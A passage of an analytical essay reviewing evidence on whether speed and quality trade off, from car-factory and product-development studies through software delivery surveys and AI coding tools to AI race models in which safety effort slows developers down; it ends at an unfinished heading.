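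The 46 plants with both figures averaged 33 hours per car and 78 defects per 100 cars. Plants that used fewer hours tended to have fewer defects, with a correlation of 0.36. This is a moderate link, in which hours account for about 13% of the variation in defects (0.36 squared). In another set of the project's figures, also for mass-market plants in 1989, the correlation is only 0.15.

MacDuffie and Krafcik also scored each plant from 0 to 100 for how lean it was. Half of the score came from having small stocks and little space set aside for repairs. The other half came from personnel practices, such as training, teamwork and letting workers inspect their own work.

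| Group of plants | Number | Production steps automated | Lean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below-average productivity, and nearly all below-average quality | 19 | 16% | 32 |
| Above-average productivity, below-average quality | 6 | 32% | 35 |
| Above average on both | 15 | about 30% | 54 |
| Under 25 hours per car and under 50 defects per 100 cars | 6 | 36% | 82 |

Hardly any plants combined good quality with low productivity. If extra hours were the usual way to get a better car, that group should have been large. The six plants with good productivity and poor quality were about as automated as the plants that did well on both, but barely leaner than the worst group, so automation may have saved them hours without improving quality as much.

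The lean score correlated more strongly with hours (−0.59) and defects (−0.63) than hours and defects did with each other. Small stocks and good personnel practices mattered about equally for hours, but personnel practices mattered more for defects. MacDuffie and Krafcik suspect that a plant can cut its stocks just to save money, without giving workers the skills to remove the causes of defects.

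*Relationship Between Just-in-Time Manufacturing Practices and Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies from 1992 to 2008, found a similar pattern outside the car industry. Overall, just-in-time practices, such as keeping little inventory, were associated with better performance, but some practices had no link with some outcomes.

### Is the lean score just a label for Japanese firms?

All six plants in the best group were Japanese-owned, four in Japan and two in North America. The lean score may therefore reflect something else that Japanese firms had in common. MacDuffie and Pil reply that they asked only about practices that any plant could adopt, and that some American and European plants had used work teams for more than a decade. Six American-owned plants were also in the group that did well on both measures. These points are a fair defence of the questions, but they don't rule out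 other advantages that the Japanese-owned plants shared.

One likely advantage was cars that were easier to assemble. The researchers could adjust for how hard a design was to weld and paint, but they had no good measure of how hard it was to assemble. They found that the age of the design mattered more than any of their other control variables, such as plant size, and they think this is because engineers had designed newer models to be easier to manufacture. MacDuffie and Pil note that a firm which develops models quickly will have newer designs on average. Fast product development may therefore partly explain why some factories did well, although we can't tell from the data how much.

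### Automation and lean production together

MacDuffie and Krafcik argue that automation works best in a lean plant. They divided the plants they studied into four groups, which allows the comparison needed to test for complements as Milgrom and Roberts define them.

| | Mass production | Lean production |
|---|---|---|
| Less automated | 41 hours, 104 defects | 35 hours, 73 defects |
| More automated | 30 hours, 79 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

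The highly automated lean plants clearly did best, but the benefits of automation and lean production seem mostly to add up rather than strengthen each other. Under mass production, the more automated plants used 11 fewer hours and had 25 fewer defects than the less automated ones. Under lean production, the differences were almost the same, at 13 fewer hours and 24 fewer defects.

The argument looks stronger in percentages. Automation was associated with 27% fewer hours in mass-production plants and 37% fewer in lean ones. But an hour of labour costs a firm the same in either kind of plant, so the plain differences are probably the right measure for hours. Either comparison is shaky, because very few lean plants had little automation.

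*Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance* (MacDuffie, 1995) tested a related idea more formally with the same survey. MacDuffie grouped practices into three bundles: work organisation, personnel policies, and small stocks and small repair areas. His predictions of productivity and quality improved when he allowed the effect of one bundle to depend on the others. This is better evidence that working practices can be complements in the strict sense.

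### The same factories five years later

MacDuffie and Pil surveyed 88 plants in 1993 and 1994 for *Performance Findings of the International Assembly Plant Study*. In Europe, the average time to assemble a car fell from 36.9 hours in 1989 to 25.3, and defects fell from 91 to 61 per 100 cars. American-owned plants in North America went from 24.9 hours to 21.7 and cut defects almost as much as the European plants did. Plants in Japan saved little time but had 15% fewer defects.

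The exception was a group of newly industrialising countries, including Korea, Brazil and Mexico. Their plants reduced hours almost as much as the European ones, but defects rose by about 10%. MacDuffie and Pil put this down to labour conflict in Korea and a boom in demand there, which led firms to put volume first. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the quality figures cover only four plants in 1989 and six in the later survey, and some of the fall in hours came from new Korean factories joining the sample. Among plants in these countries that took part in both surveys, hours fell by only 14%.

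The European and American results are reasonable evidence that both measures can improve together, because whole regions improved on both within five years. The European quality figures are less representative than they look, since they cover only plants that sold cars in the United States, and those mostly made expensive models. MacDuffie and Pil think the American firms gained largely by streamlining fairly traditional methods, so lean production may not have been necessary to improve on both measures.

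They also knew of some firms that had raised quality mainly by spending more on inspection and repair after assembly. Buyers would see the same improvement as from firms that had stopped making the faults, but inspection and repair take up working hours. So a regional average may combine plants where better quality saved work with plants where it added work.

None of these figures measures lead time. Hours per car are closer to engineering hours.

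### Does quality have to come first?

Ferdows and De Meyer (1990), in *Lasting Improvements in Manufacturing Performance*, argue that a manufacturer can avoid trade-offs by improving things in the right order. It should start with quality and, while still working on that, make production more dependable, then faster, and only then try directly to cut costs. In their "sand cone" model, effort is like sand poured into a cone, which can't grow taller unless its base grows wider. Speed in this model includes how quickly a firm can introduce a new product, so a firm that wanted to develop products faster would start by improving quality.

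They adapted the idea from Jinichiro Nakane, who believed that Japanese manufacturers followed a similar sequence but dealt with cost before flexibility. The case for a sequence is that some improvements seem to help others but not the reverse. For instance, improving quality often reduces costs, but cutting costs doesn't seem to improve quality.

To test the model, Ferdows and De Meyer surveyed 167 respondents from large European manufacturers, who estimated how their performance had changed between 1985 and 1987. On average, respondents reported that conformance quality had improved by 9%, on-time delivery by 8% and development speed by 6%, while unit costs had not changed. Ferdows and De Meyer reasoned that if trade-offs were the rule, most firms would have improved on only one of these four measures, but 62% improved on more than one.

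This is a weak test. Suppose each firm tossed a coin for each of the four measures and improved whenever it landed heads. About 69% of firms would improve on more than one measure, since the chance of no heads is 1/16 and the chance of exactly one is 4/16. So 62% is what one might see if the four measures were unrelated. The result does count against a strict trade-off, in which every gain causes a loss somewhere else, but few defenders of trade-offs believe in that, since better machines can help every firm over two years. Ferdows and De Meyer also had to assume that most of the firms had no slack at the start, because a firm that has been wasting effort can improve on several measures at once.

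The survey's correlations are more informative. Firms that improved conformance quality more also tended to speed up development more, but the correlation was only 0.19. Gains in development speed correlated more strongly with gains in on-time delivery (0.29). Changes in unit cost were almost uncorrelated with changes in conformance quality (0.04) or development speed (−0.08), perhaps because two years was too short for the savings to appear. Respondents reported all their changes over the same two years, so the survey can't show whether quality came first. Ferdows and De Meyer say they cannot prove the model.

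*Searching for the sandcone in the GMRG data* looked for the same pattern in an international survey by plotting each manufacturer's performance against the number of good practices it used. The points formed a rugby ball shape. Firms with few practices mostly did badly and firms with many mostly did well, while those in between varied widely. A firm that could move along the ball's upper edge as it added practices would see gains early, and the paper suggests that starting with quality practices might make this possible. This fits the sand cone, but it would also fit any other sequence that produced early gains. A proper test would record what each firm improved first and then track how its performance changed.

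*Tradeoffs in Manufacturing?* (Rosenzweig and Easton, 2010) combined two decades of research on quality, delivery, flexibility and cost, and found that manufacturers, on average, do not report trade-offs between them. The result depended on how researchers measured each variable, whether firms had improvement programmes in place, and what unit was studied, such as plants or firms. Most of the studies observed each firm only once, and Rosenzweig and Easton discuss how this limits the conclusions.

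A manager's report that a plant does well on both cost and quality doesn't show what would happen if the plant had to cut costs next month. A survey of the four invented carmakers would find no trade-off either. Sarmiento, Sarkis and Byrne (2010), in *Manufacturing capabilities and performance*, raise a related problem about what a firm is compared with. A firm may improve on everything for ten years compared with its own past, while gaining on its rivals in cost and falling behind them in quality.

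### Faster projects and more successful products

*Consequences of new product development speed*, a 2013 journal article by Cankurtaran, Langerak and Griffin, is the main summary of the evidence on product development. It averages the correlations from earlier studies, correcting for sampling and measurement error. The version in Cankurtaran's thesis, *Essays On Accelerated Product Development*, gives a correlation of 0.31 between development speed and new product success. If speed and success followed bell curves, about 60% of the faster half of projects would be in the more successful half. Speed also correlated with market success (0.28) and financial success (0.29).

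They also looked at results closer to the development work itself. Faster projects tended to have lower costs, better-timed launches and a greater product advantage, which roughly means that the product was better than its competitors. Technical quality was the exception. On average, the studies showed no reliable link between technical quality and speed in either direction.

One possible reason speed went with product advantage but not with technical quality is that product advantage depends on what else is on sale. A good camera that would look ordinary if launched on time can stand out if launched a year early, because it competes with older models. A firm could therefore gain product advantage through speed alone.

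The link between speed and success also varied widely between studies, and sampling and measurement errors explained only about 5% of that variation. Much of the rest must come from real differences between firms or from how researchers did their work. The link depended on whether researchers chose firms at random, measured speed with one question or several, and measured it in absolute or relative terms. For some kinds of study, it was no longer statistically significant. Cankurtaran accepts that the trade-off view and the opposite view may each be right under different conditions.

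The relationship may also be curved. Lukas and Menon (2004), in *New product quality*, sent questionnaires to the marketing executives of 600 randomly chosen German makers of industrial goods. They defined quality as how well a product met expectations of workmanship and reliability at launch, which is close to conformance quality. They found an inverted U, with quality highest at moderate speeds.

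A correlation measures only how well a straight line fits, so it can miss a curve like this. Suppose five firms develop products at speeds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their quality scores are 6, 9, 10, 9 and 6. Quality rises and then falls as speed increases, yet the correlation is zero. So the lack of a link with technical quality could mean that speed makes no difference, or that speeding up improves quality at slow firms and reduces it at fast ones. The meta-analysis can't distinguish between these because it used only ordinary correlations.

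Lukas and Menon suggest that very slow projects suffer because people with too much time become complacent. But these projects could instead run late because their products are full of faults, in which case speeding them up would not improve quality. The fall in quality at high speeds is harder to explain away, and the trade-off view predicts it for firms that are already quick.

### Quality management and fast development

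*The Relationship between Quality Management Practices, Infrastructure and Fast Product Innovation* (Flynn, 1994) examines whether firms that practise quality management develop products faster. It uses survey data from 712 people at 42 US plants that made electronics, machinery or vehicle parts. Flynn sorted the plants into fast, medium and slow innovators by their self-reported speed in introducing new products compared with their industry. In the scores below, lower is better, and the last column is the chance of seeing differences this large if the groups were the same.

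| Average score | Fast | Medium | Slow | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design for reliability and easy manufacture | 2.64 | 3.30 | 3.57 | 0.002 |
| Clean, well-organised workplace | 3.34 | 3.64 | 3.94 | 0.03 |
| Senior managers' leadership on quality | 3.35 | 3.69 | 3.76 | 0.05 |
| Process control | 2.55 | 3.07 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| New product quality | 3.20 | 3.53 | 3.48 | 0.48 |

Flynn concludes that fast innovation depends on quality. The scores partly support this, since the fast plants did much better at designing products that were easy to make. But they weren't clearly better at process control, which is central to quality management, or on the one scale about the quality of new products. Flynn lists that scale among management practices, so it may not have measured how good the products were.

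The sample may also have been too small to detect a difference. Flynn checked whether a plant's practices could predict its group, and her percentages imply that she classified only 28 plants. The fast plants had the best average on new product quality, so a larger survey might have found a real advantage.

The slow American-owned plants in the paper issued 779 engineering change orders a year, about twice as many as the fast ones (412) or the medium ones (379). Japanese-owned plants issued 81. Flynn took the large number as a sign that the slow plants' designs were hard to manufacture. This supports the idea that rework slows development, although the plants also differed in what they made and how much.

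*The relationship between quality management and the speed of new product development* (Sun, Zhao and Yau, 2009) used a much larger sample, 700 manufacturers in 20 countries. Firms that used total quality management and teamwork tended to develop products faster. So did firms that used quality function deployment, which turns customers' wishes into technical requirements, and value analysis, which checks whether each feature is worth its cost. Continuous improvement, which some people consider central to quality management, had no link with speed. Repenning and Sterman would expect its benefits to take years to appear in product development, so a single survey might miss them.

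Chen, Damanpour and Reilly (2010), in *Understanding Antecedents of New Product Development Speed*, combined the research on 17 possible causes of speed. They found that the way a firm organises its development process and its teams predicted speed more consistently than its strategy or the type of project. This is encouraging for managers, who can change a process more easily than they can choose simpler products. It also agrees fairly well with Clark and colleagues' account of Japanese carmakers. But a study of speed alone doesn't show whether the practices that make development faster also make the product better.

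### Why these correlations can mislead

Good management may be the most important reason for faster firms to look better. Suppose a firm's skill, m, raises both speed and quality. Each firm also decides how much to hurry, h, which adds to its speed but takes just as much away from its quality:

speed = m + h

quality = m − h

If skilled firms are no more or less inclined to hurry than others, the correlation between speed and quality is

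(variance of m − variance of h) ÷ (variance of m + variance of h)

When the variance of skill is 1.9 times the variance of hurry, the correlation between speed and quality is 0.9 ÷ 2.9, or 0.31. That matches Cankurtaran's correlation between speed and success, yet every firm in the example loses a point of quality for each point of speed it gains by hurrying. If firms differ as much in hurry as in skill, the correlation is zero, which is roughly the correlation found for technical quality.

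Success may also make firms faster, since successful firms can afford better engineers and equipment. Cankurtaran knew of no study that could show whether speed leads to success or the reverse.

Many surveys also ask managers to rate their own work. A manager who is proud of a project will probably remember it as both quick and good. If speed and quality were unrelated, but 30% of the variation in each rating came from how favorable a view the manager takes, the two ratings would still have a correlation of 0.30. The car-factory studies largely avoid this problem because buyers reported the defects and the researchers calculated the hours. Flynn avoids some of it by questioning several people at each plant. Lukas and Menon relied on one marketing executive per firm, but their main result, an inverted U, is less open to this objection because favorable views would tend to produce a rising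 line.

Surveys of launched products also leave out cancelled projects, which can bias the comparison. Suppose 100 firms each hurry one project and another 100 each run one without hurrying. The hurried projects produce 50 good products and 50 poor ones, and the firms cancel 40 of the poor ones before launch. The unhurried projects produce 70 good products and 30 poor ones, and the firms cancel only five of the poor ones. In a survey of launched products, 83% of the hurried ones are good (50 of 60), compared with 74% of the others (70 of 95). Hurrying looks like the better policy, though it produced fewer good products. The bias could also go the other way if the cancelled projects were mostly slow ones.

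Whole firms can also be missing from the data. Mapes (2002) drew much of his data from the UK Best Factory Awards, which managers of bad factories have little reason to enter. Flynn chose a more varied set of plants, but four in ten of those she approached did not take part.

Using success as a substitute for quality causes a different problem, because an early launch can raise profit even when it makes the product worse. In the numerical example from Cohen and colleagues, a firm that launches at the profit-maximizing date makes about 50% more profit than one that waits until period 7, but its product is only about half as good. A survey of firms like these would find that faster firms are more financially successful, and a reader who took success to mean quality would wrongly conclude that they also make better products. Most of the positive results on product development concern success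 of some kind, so they are weaker evidence about quality than they first appear.

### What a better study would look like

Researchers can deal with some of these problems by following the same firms over time. If a well-run firm is always well run, comparing it with its own past removes most of the effect of good management. For *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, researchers visited 26 steel plants that all used the same process and collected precise data on their output, technology and working practices over several years. They found that plants were more productive when they adopted a coherent system of new practices. The study was better controlled than a survey of different industries can be, but it measured productivity in steelmaking rather than the speed of product development.

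A comparable study of product development would cover every project a firm started, including those it cancelled. It would take dates from project records and measure quality through warranty claims and independent tests, so that nobody rated their own work. The firm would introduce a practice such as early testing in some projects before others, preferably choosing them at random, because managers might otherwise give the new method to their best teams or to projects already in trouble.

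Such a study would be slow and expensive. A carmaker may start only a few new models a year, each takes several years to develop, and some faults appear only after customers have driven the car for a while. The firm would also have to run half its projects without a practice it believed in, which few managers would be happy to do.

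## Does software development show speed and quality rising together?

Speed and quality are much easier to study in software than in the car industry. A team may finish dozens of changes to a program in a week. The version control system that stores the code logs the date of each change, and most teams keep a list of the faults that testers and users report. Researchers can therefore often measure speed and conformance quality from these records instead of relying on managers' opinions. Software is also closer to AI development than cars are, since AI developers spend much of their time writing and testing code.

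But early care may save less time in software. A late fix to a car can mean cutting a new steel die, whereas a programmer can often correct a fault and send the new version to every customer the same day. *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998) quotes a remark managers made to the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University: "I'd rather have it wrong than have it late." The break-even point in the 100-fault project showed that those managers are right if late fixes take little enough work.

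### Thirty products at one firm

The institute developed the Capability Maturity Model, a scale of how well an organisation manages its software projects. At level 1, the organisation has little fixed process, and success depends on individual effort. At level 2, managers plan and track each project. At level 3, the whole organisation follows a documented process. At level 4, it measures how well that process works, and at level 5, it uses the measurements to keep improving the process.

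The best-known test of whether process maturity saves time is *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000), which studied 30 software products from one large IT firm. According to an earlier version of the paper, from 1998, the site was a division of a firm with annual revenue of $1 billion. Between 1984 and 1996, the division wrote 3.5 million lines of code for a materials management system and worked hard to improve its process.

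The researchers measured quality by the defects that developers found before handing a product over and those that the customer found in acceptance tests. They also recorded effort, which corresponds to engineering hours, and cycle time, which is roughly lead time. They then estimated equations of this form, with controls for the size of the product and how ambiguous or complex it was:

ln(quality) = constant + a × ln(maturity) + controls

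ln(effort) = constant + b × ln(quality) + c × ln(maturity) + controls

Here c is the effort that the process itself adds, such as hours spent on reviews and documents. The saving through better quality is b × a, so the net effect of maturity on effort is c + (b × a). An equation for cycle time works the same way.

In the 1998 version, a 1% increase in quality reduced effort by 0.61% and cycle time by 0.45%. If that held for large changes, doubling quality would cut effort by about 35% and cycle time by about 27%. The net saving also depends on how much effort higher maturity directly adds. Suppose a 1% increase in maturity raises quality by 1% and directly adds 0.3% to effort (both numbers are invented). Effort would then fall by about 0.3% overall (0.3 − 0.61). Higher maturity would increase overall effort only if it directly added more than 0.61%.

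The 2000 paper found that greater maturity directly added to development effort, but higher quality saved more effort than that, so on balance the more mature process reduced both effort and cycle time. This is fairly direct evidence that speed and quality can improve together. It also explains why managers might doubt that they can, because the hours spent on a review are easy to see, but nobody records the hours of rework it prevented.

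Two other results from the 1998 paper help explain the savings. Maturity seemed to reduce the defects that customers found only by reducing the defects that developers had found earlier. Harter and colleagues conclude that a firm cannot make a product high quality by testing it at the end. Higher quality also went with lower costs in seven of nine supporting activities, including management, quality assurance and computer operations. Senior managers, for example, spent less of their expensive time dealing with errors. These savings were larger than the savings in development, so a firm that counted only its programmers' hours would underestimate the benefit.

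Quality improved with each new initiative, but by less each time. A firm that already works carefully should therefore expect a smaller benefit, and at some point the direct cost of more process will probably exceed the benefit.

### How far the result carries

Thirty products from one division are a small sample, and the division's maturity rose while computers, programming tools and the staff's experience were also improving. The products were also parts of one system, which the programmers must have come to know better over time. Harter and colleagues got similar results with several statistical methods, including one meant to account for quality and speed affecting each other, but no method can fully separate maturity from everything else that changed there. A later paper by Harter and Slaughter seems to use data from the same division, so it isn't an independent check.

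Other evidence on the maturity scale is broader but weaker. Carnegie Mellon University (2004) published a collection of 23 cases, in which seven organisations reported schedule benefits and seven cases showed measured improvements in quality. But the university had created the scale, and firms whose programmes failed had little reason to send in their results. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects from four organisations at level 5, and found that most of the factors researchers had thought important to effort, quality and cycle time mattered less there. That suggests mature firms are more predictable, but the study didn't include less mature firms for comparison, so it doesn't show that mature firms are faster.

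A misspelt menu and a dangerous failure also each count as one defect. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) describe a software fault that could shift a Jaguar into reverse by itself, which led the company to recall 68,000 cars. A process could save a lot of time by removing hundreds of small faults and still miss one like that.

### The DORA surveys

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a research programme on how organisations deliver software. Its surveys grew out of work that began in 2013, and the programme has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. Its central claim is that the best teams are both fast and reliable.

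DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses from June and July 2025. It measures speed, or "throughput", by how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often the team releases software, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. It measures "instability" by the share of changes that need immediate repair and the share of releases made only to fix a bug users had encountered. Both instability measures are mainly about conformance quality.

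The "lead time for changes" in these surveys starts when a programmer commits finished code to the shared repository. A team could spend six months writing a feature, release it within an hour of committing it, and report a lead time of one hour. So the surveys cover only the last part of the lead time that the car researchers measured.

The idea behind the claim resembles Ohno's reason for keeping small piles of parts. If a team releases 200 changes at once and the program crashes, any of the 200 could be the cause. A team that releases five at a time has only five to check, and the people who wrote them still remember what they did. According to the foreword to the 2025 report, many firms once released software only once a year because each release caused such chaos. The early surveys suggested that they should release far more often, in smaller pieces.

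DORA used a statistical method called cluster analysis to sort the 2025 respondents into seven groups with similar answers.

| Group | Share of respondents | Throughput | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonious high-achievers | 20% | High | High |
| Pragmatic performers | 20% | Above average | High |
| Stable and methodical | 15% | Low | High |
| Constrained by process | 17% | Held back by inefficient processes | High |
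| Legacy bottleneck | 11% | Regular updates | Low |
| High impact, low cadence | 7% | Low | Low |
| Foundational challenges | 10% | Low | Low |

DORA concludes from the top two groups that the trade-off between speed and stability is a "myth". The table is evidence against a simple trade-off across teams, because no group is clearly fast and unstable, though the legacy bottleneck group comes closest. The report oddly uses the "high impact, low cadence" teams to warn about speed without stability, even though their throughput is low. But 15% of respondents were in stable but slow teams, and each team could still face its own trade-off, like the four invented carmakers.

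### Doubts about the sample and the groups

Respondents chose to take part, and people who answer a long survey about software delivery may work in better-run teams than most. So the 40% in the top two groups is not an estimate for the whole industry. Each person also reported both their team's speed and its failures from memory, in broad bands such as "8%-16%", so the data have the usual problems of self-reporting.

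Some of the questions could create a link between speed and stability, or obscure a real one. Recovery time counts towards throughput, but a team whose faults are minor will recover faster and also have fewer emergencies, so it scores well on both throughput and stability for the same reason. DORA describes its figures as applying to a single application or service, but its question about release frequency refers to "your organization". A large company with mediocre teams could therefore report frequent releases simply because it has many teams.

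The groups are partly a product of the method, because cluster analysis sorts people into groups even when they vary along a smooth range. Throughput and instability were only two of the eight measures DORA used, and the others included burnout, friction and how effective people felt. DORA says the groups' names and descriptions are its own interpretation. The analyst firm RedMonk notes that earlier reports sorted teams into low, medium, high and elite performers. This makes it hard to tell whether the share of teams that are both fast and stable has changed.

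DORA describes its 2025 results as comparisons between people, not causal effects, and notes that a survey covers a single point in time. The surveys are best read as evidence that fast, stable teams are common, which is a weaker result than that of Harter and colleagues.

### Speeding up only the coding

AI coding tools offer a different test, because they make writing code much quicker and a team can adopt one without changing how it reviews or tests it. If speed and quality rose together automatically, faults should have fallen as these tools spread.

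DORA's surveys suggest that speed and quality did not rise together as developers adopted AI. In 2024, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. By 2025, when 90% of respondents used AI at work, people who had adopted it more fully reported higher throughput than otherwise similar people, but still reported more instability. These differences were modest, at around a fifth of a standard deviation or less. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarizes the result as better throughput, often with less stability.

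Releasing more software can't by itself explain the rise in instability, because both measures of it are shares. A team that made twice as many changes of the same quality would get the same score. So either changes became more likely to fail, or teams caught fewer of the bad ones.

Yet 59% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their code, and only 10% thought it had made it worse. Both could be true if the code looks good by itself but causes problems when combined with the rest of the system. Developers may also misjudge the tools' effects. DORA cites an experiment by the research organisation METR in which AI tools from early 2025 made developers 19% slower, though the developers believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

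DORA found no sign that instability did less harm where people used more AI, as it might have if AI let teams fix the extra failures quickly. Unstable teams still had worse products and more burnout.

### Code before and after Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses data from code repositories rather than developers' beliefs. It examines open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files and run tests. Projects that use Cursor often store a Cursor settings file alongside their code, so the researchers dated adoption from when that file first appeared. They matched 806 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted it.

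They then compared how the two groups changed. Suppose an automatic checker finds 100 possible problems in a typical project in both groups, and a year later finds 150 in the projects that adopted Cursor and 115 in the others. The estimated effect of Cursor would be an increase of about 30% (150 ÷ 115), because a 15% rise would probably have happened anyway. This estimate assumes that the two groups were following the same trend before adoption, and the researchers' checks of the preceding months found no evidence against that.

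| Average change after adopting Cursor | Estimate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6% | No |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Complexity of the code | +41.6% | Yes |

Speed rose only briefly, which the averages don't show. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55% more commits. After two months the gain in speed had disappeared, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

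More complex code could itself slow a project down, because programmers have to understand it before they can change it. He and colleagues estimated this effect with a second model, in which the lines a project adds next month depend on its complexity this month, raised to the power −0.718. Doubling the complexity would therefore cut the lines added by about 39%, since 2 to the power −0.718 is 0.61. For warnings the power is −0.588, and doubling them would cut the lines added by about a third. (The paper prints 64.5% and 50.3%, which seem to come from leaving out the minus signs.)

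By the same formula, the 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%, far too little to cancel a threefold gain. He and colleagues agree that messier code can't fully explain why the gain didn't last, and suspect that many developers got excited about Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers were still adjusting their Cursor settings, the gain in speed continued. So the study is evidence that Cursor left projects with more complicated code, but weaker evidence that the complexity used up all the time saved.

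Most of the extra warnings arose because the projects had more code. After adjusting for the amount of code, the researchers found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, although it still raised complexity by about 9%. A project that grew equally fast without AI might have had almost as many warnings.

The study measures how easy the code is to maintain, not how often it fails. The checker raises false alarms, and complicated code can work well. The projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors, and many open-source projects have no dedicated testers. The researchers think that a company with compulsory reviews might have done better. The data end in August 2025, and the tools have improved a lot since.

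### More recent figures

Evidence from 2026 still shows many teams receiving code faster than they can handle it. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarises data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for other firms. Across 28 million automated runs, average throughput rose 59% in a year, but almost all of the gain went to the top 5% of teams. AI-generated code also broke more often and took longer to fix, according to the summary. These figures come from logs, so they are more reliable than opinions about speed, but CircleCI sells testing services and has an interest in the conclusion.

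*Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, by Faros AI, another company with something to sell, reports that developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more sets of changes, while their organisations delivered software no faster. If the number of changes almost doubles and the same people have to review them, a queue will form at the review stage, so speeding up coding alone may not speed up delivery.

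Developers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them have also fallen. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% said they noticed less friction in their work than before AI.

The timing of the gains is less clear. In a 2026 report on the financial return from AI tools, DORA expects productivity to dip for one to three months before it rises, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). The Cursor projects showed the opposite pattern, with a burst followed by a return to normal. Volunteers on a small project can start using a tool fully right away, whereas a company may have to train people and rearrange its reviews first. But the DORA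 report is mainly a framework for estimating returns, and InfoQ (2026) quotes its warning to treat the figures as a "high-uncertainty estimate".

### Does better testing prevent the loss?

In theory, a team with good early checks should benefit more from an AI tool. Suppose the tool halves the original work on the 100-fault project from 40 weeks to 20 but raises the number of faults to 150.

| | No early checks | Early checks |
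|---|---|---|
| Total time without the tool (weeks) | 85 | 68 |
| Total time with the tool (weeks) | 87.5 | 60 |
| Faults that reach customers without the tool | 10 | 4 |
| Faults that reach customers with the tool | 15 | 6 |

The tool makes the project slightly slower without the checks and eight weeks faster with them, so the tool and the checks are complements in Milgrom and Roberts' sense. A firm that adopted both would be faster and have fewer escaped faults than when it had neither. But a firm that already had the checks would gain speed and lose some quality by adding the tool. The two are complements only because the tool causes more faults. If there were still only 100 faults, the tool would save 20 weeks with or without the checks.

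DORA looked for this kind of interaction in its 2025 data. It started with 15 practices that might make AI more useful and found good evidence for seven. In teams that had these practices, AI use was associated with larger benefits. The seven include working in small batches, strong version control and a good internal platform (the shared tools a company's developers use to build and release software). Small batches make faults easier to find, and version control makes it easy to undo a bad change. Automated testing isn't one of the seven, so the survey doesn't directly support the idea that testing prevents the extra instability. DORA also wonders whether the established practices are still enough.

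The same report describes a trial at Adidas, where teams that got quick feedback and could work independently became 20% to 30% more productive with AI. Teams that had to fit their work into the company's large central business system gained little or nothing. This looks like another case of complements, but the figures count commits, changes and features delivered, not faults.

He and colleagues recommend that projects using AI require more tests as they add code, and that they stop to simplify the code when its complexity passes a limit. These suggestions are sensible, but the study did not test them. The researchers had no measure of how thoroughly each project tested its code, so they could not compare projects that tested more thoroughly with those that tested less.

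Some companies are already acting on the same idea. Spotify's developers more than doubled the number of changes they merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company then reviewed its controls and changed its testing, its monitoring and its ability to reverse a bad release. We would expect these changes if the company's main constraint had become checking code rather than writing it.

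## How do models of AI races treat the effect of safety on speed?

An AI race model describes developers who compete to reach some AI capability first and choose how much effort to put into safety. In most of these models, a developer who takes more care reaches the capability later. In a few, developers' choices don't affect safety progress. Only one, in a side calculation, lets safety work advance development. Several well-known conclusions, such as the danger of having many competitors, depend on the assumption that more care slows a developer down.

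### Safety as a handicap

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. The team with the highest score wins, where

score = capability − safety

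A team that wins without a disaster gets 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival, so losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The second team's expected utility would then be about s − Δ instead of (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams, so it gains by overtaking only if s is more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses safety of Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.6.

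If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses safety of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With µ and e both at 1, each of two teams chooses 0.5, and each of five teams chooses 0.2. The warning about many competitors comes from this drop in safety as n rises.

The danger in this model comes mostly from subtracting safety from the score. If each point of safety lowered the score by only k points instead of one, dividing the score by k would give the original race with µ/k in place of µ. In the five-team race, setting k to a half would double the safety level to 0.4, and setting it to a fifth would lead every team to choose full safety, even though safety would still lower the score. If safety raised the score, every team would choose full safety no matter how much it hated its rivals.

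Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks gains little, but they don't consider a case in which safety helps a team win. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) give the reasoning for subtracting safety from speed, which is that safety measures are costly and therefore slow a developer down.

They use the same model to study a clause under which the winner gives away part of its profits. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, enmity is 1, and everyone pledges half the prize to causes that they regard as 40% as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.48, because winning matters less. In this model, the clause can improve safety only because safety slows teams down.

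### One per cent faster or one per cent slower

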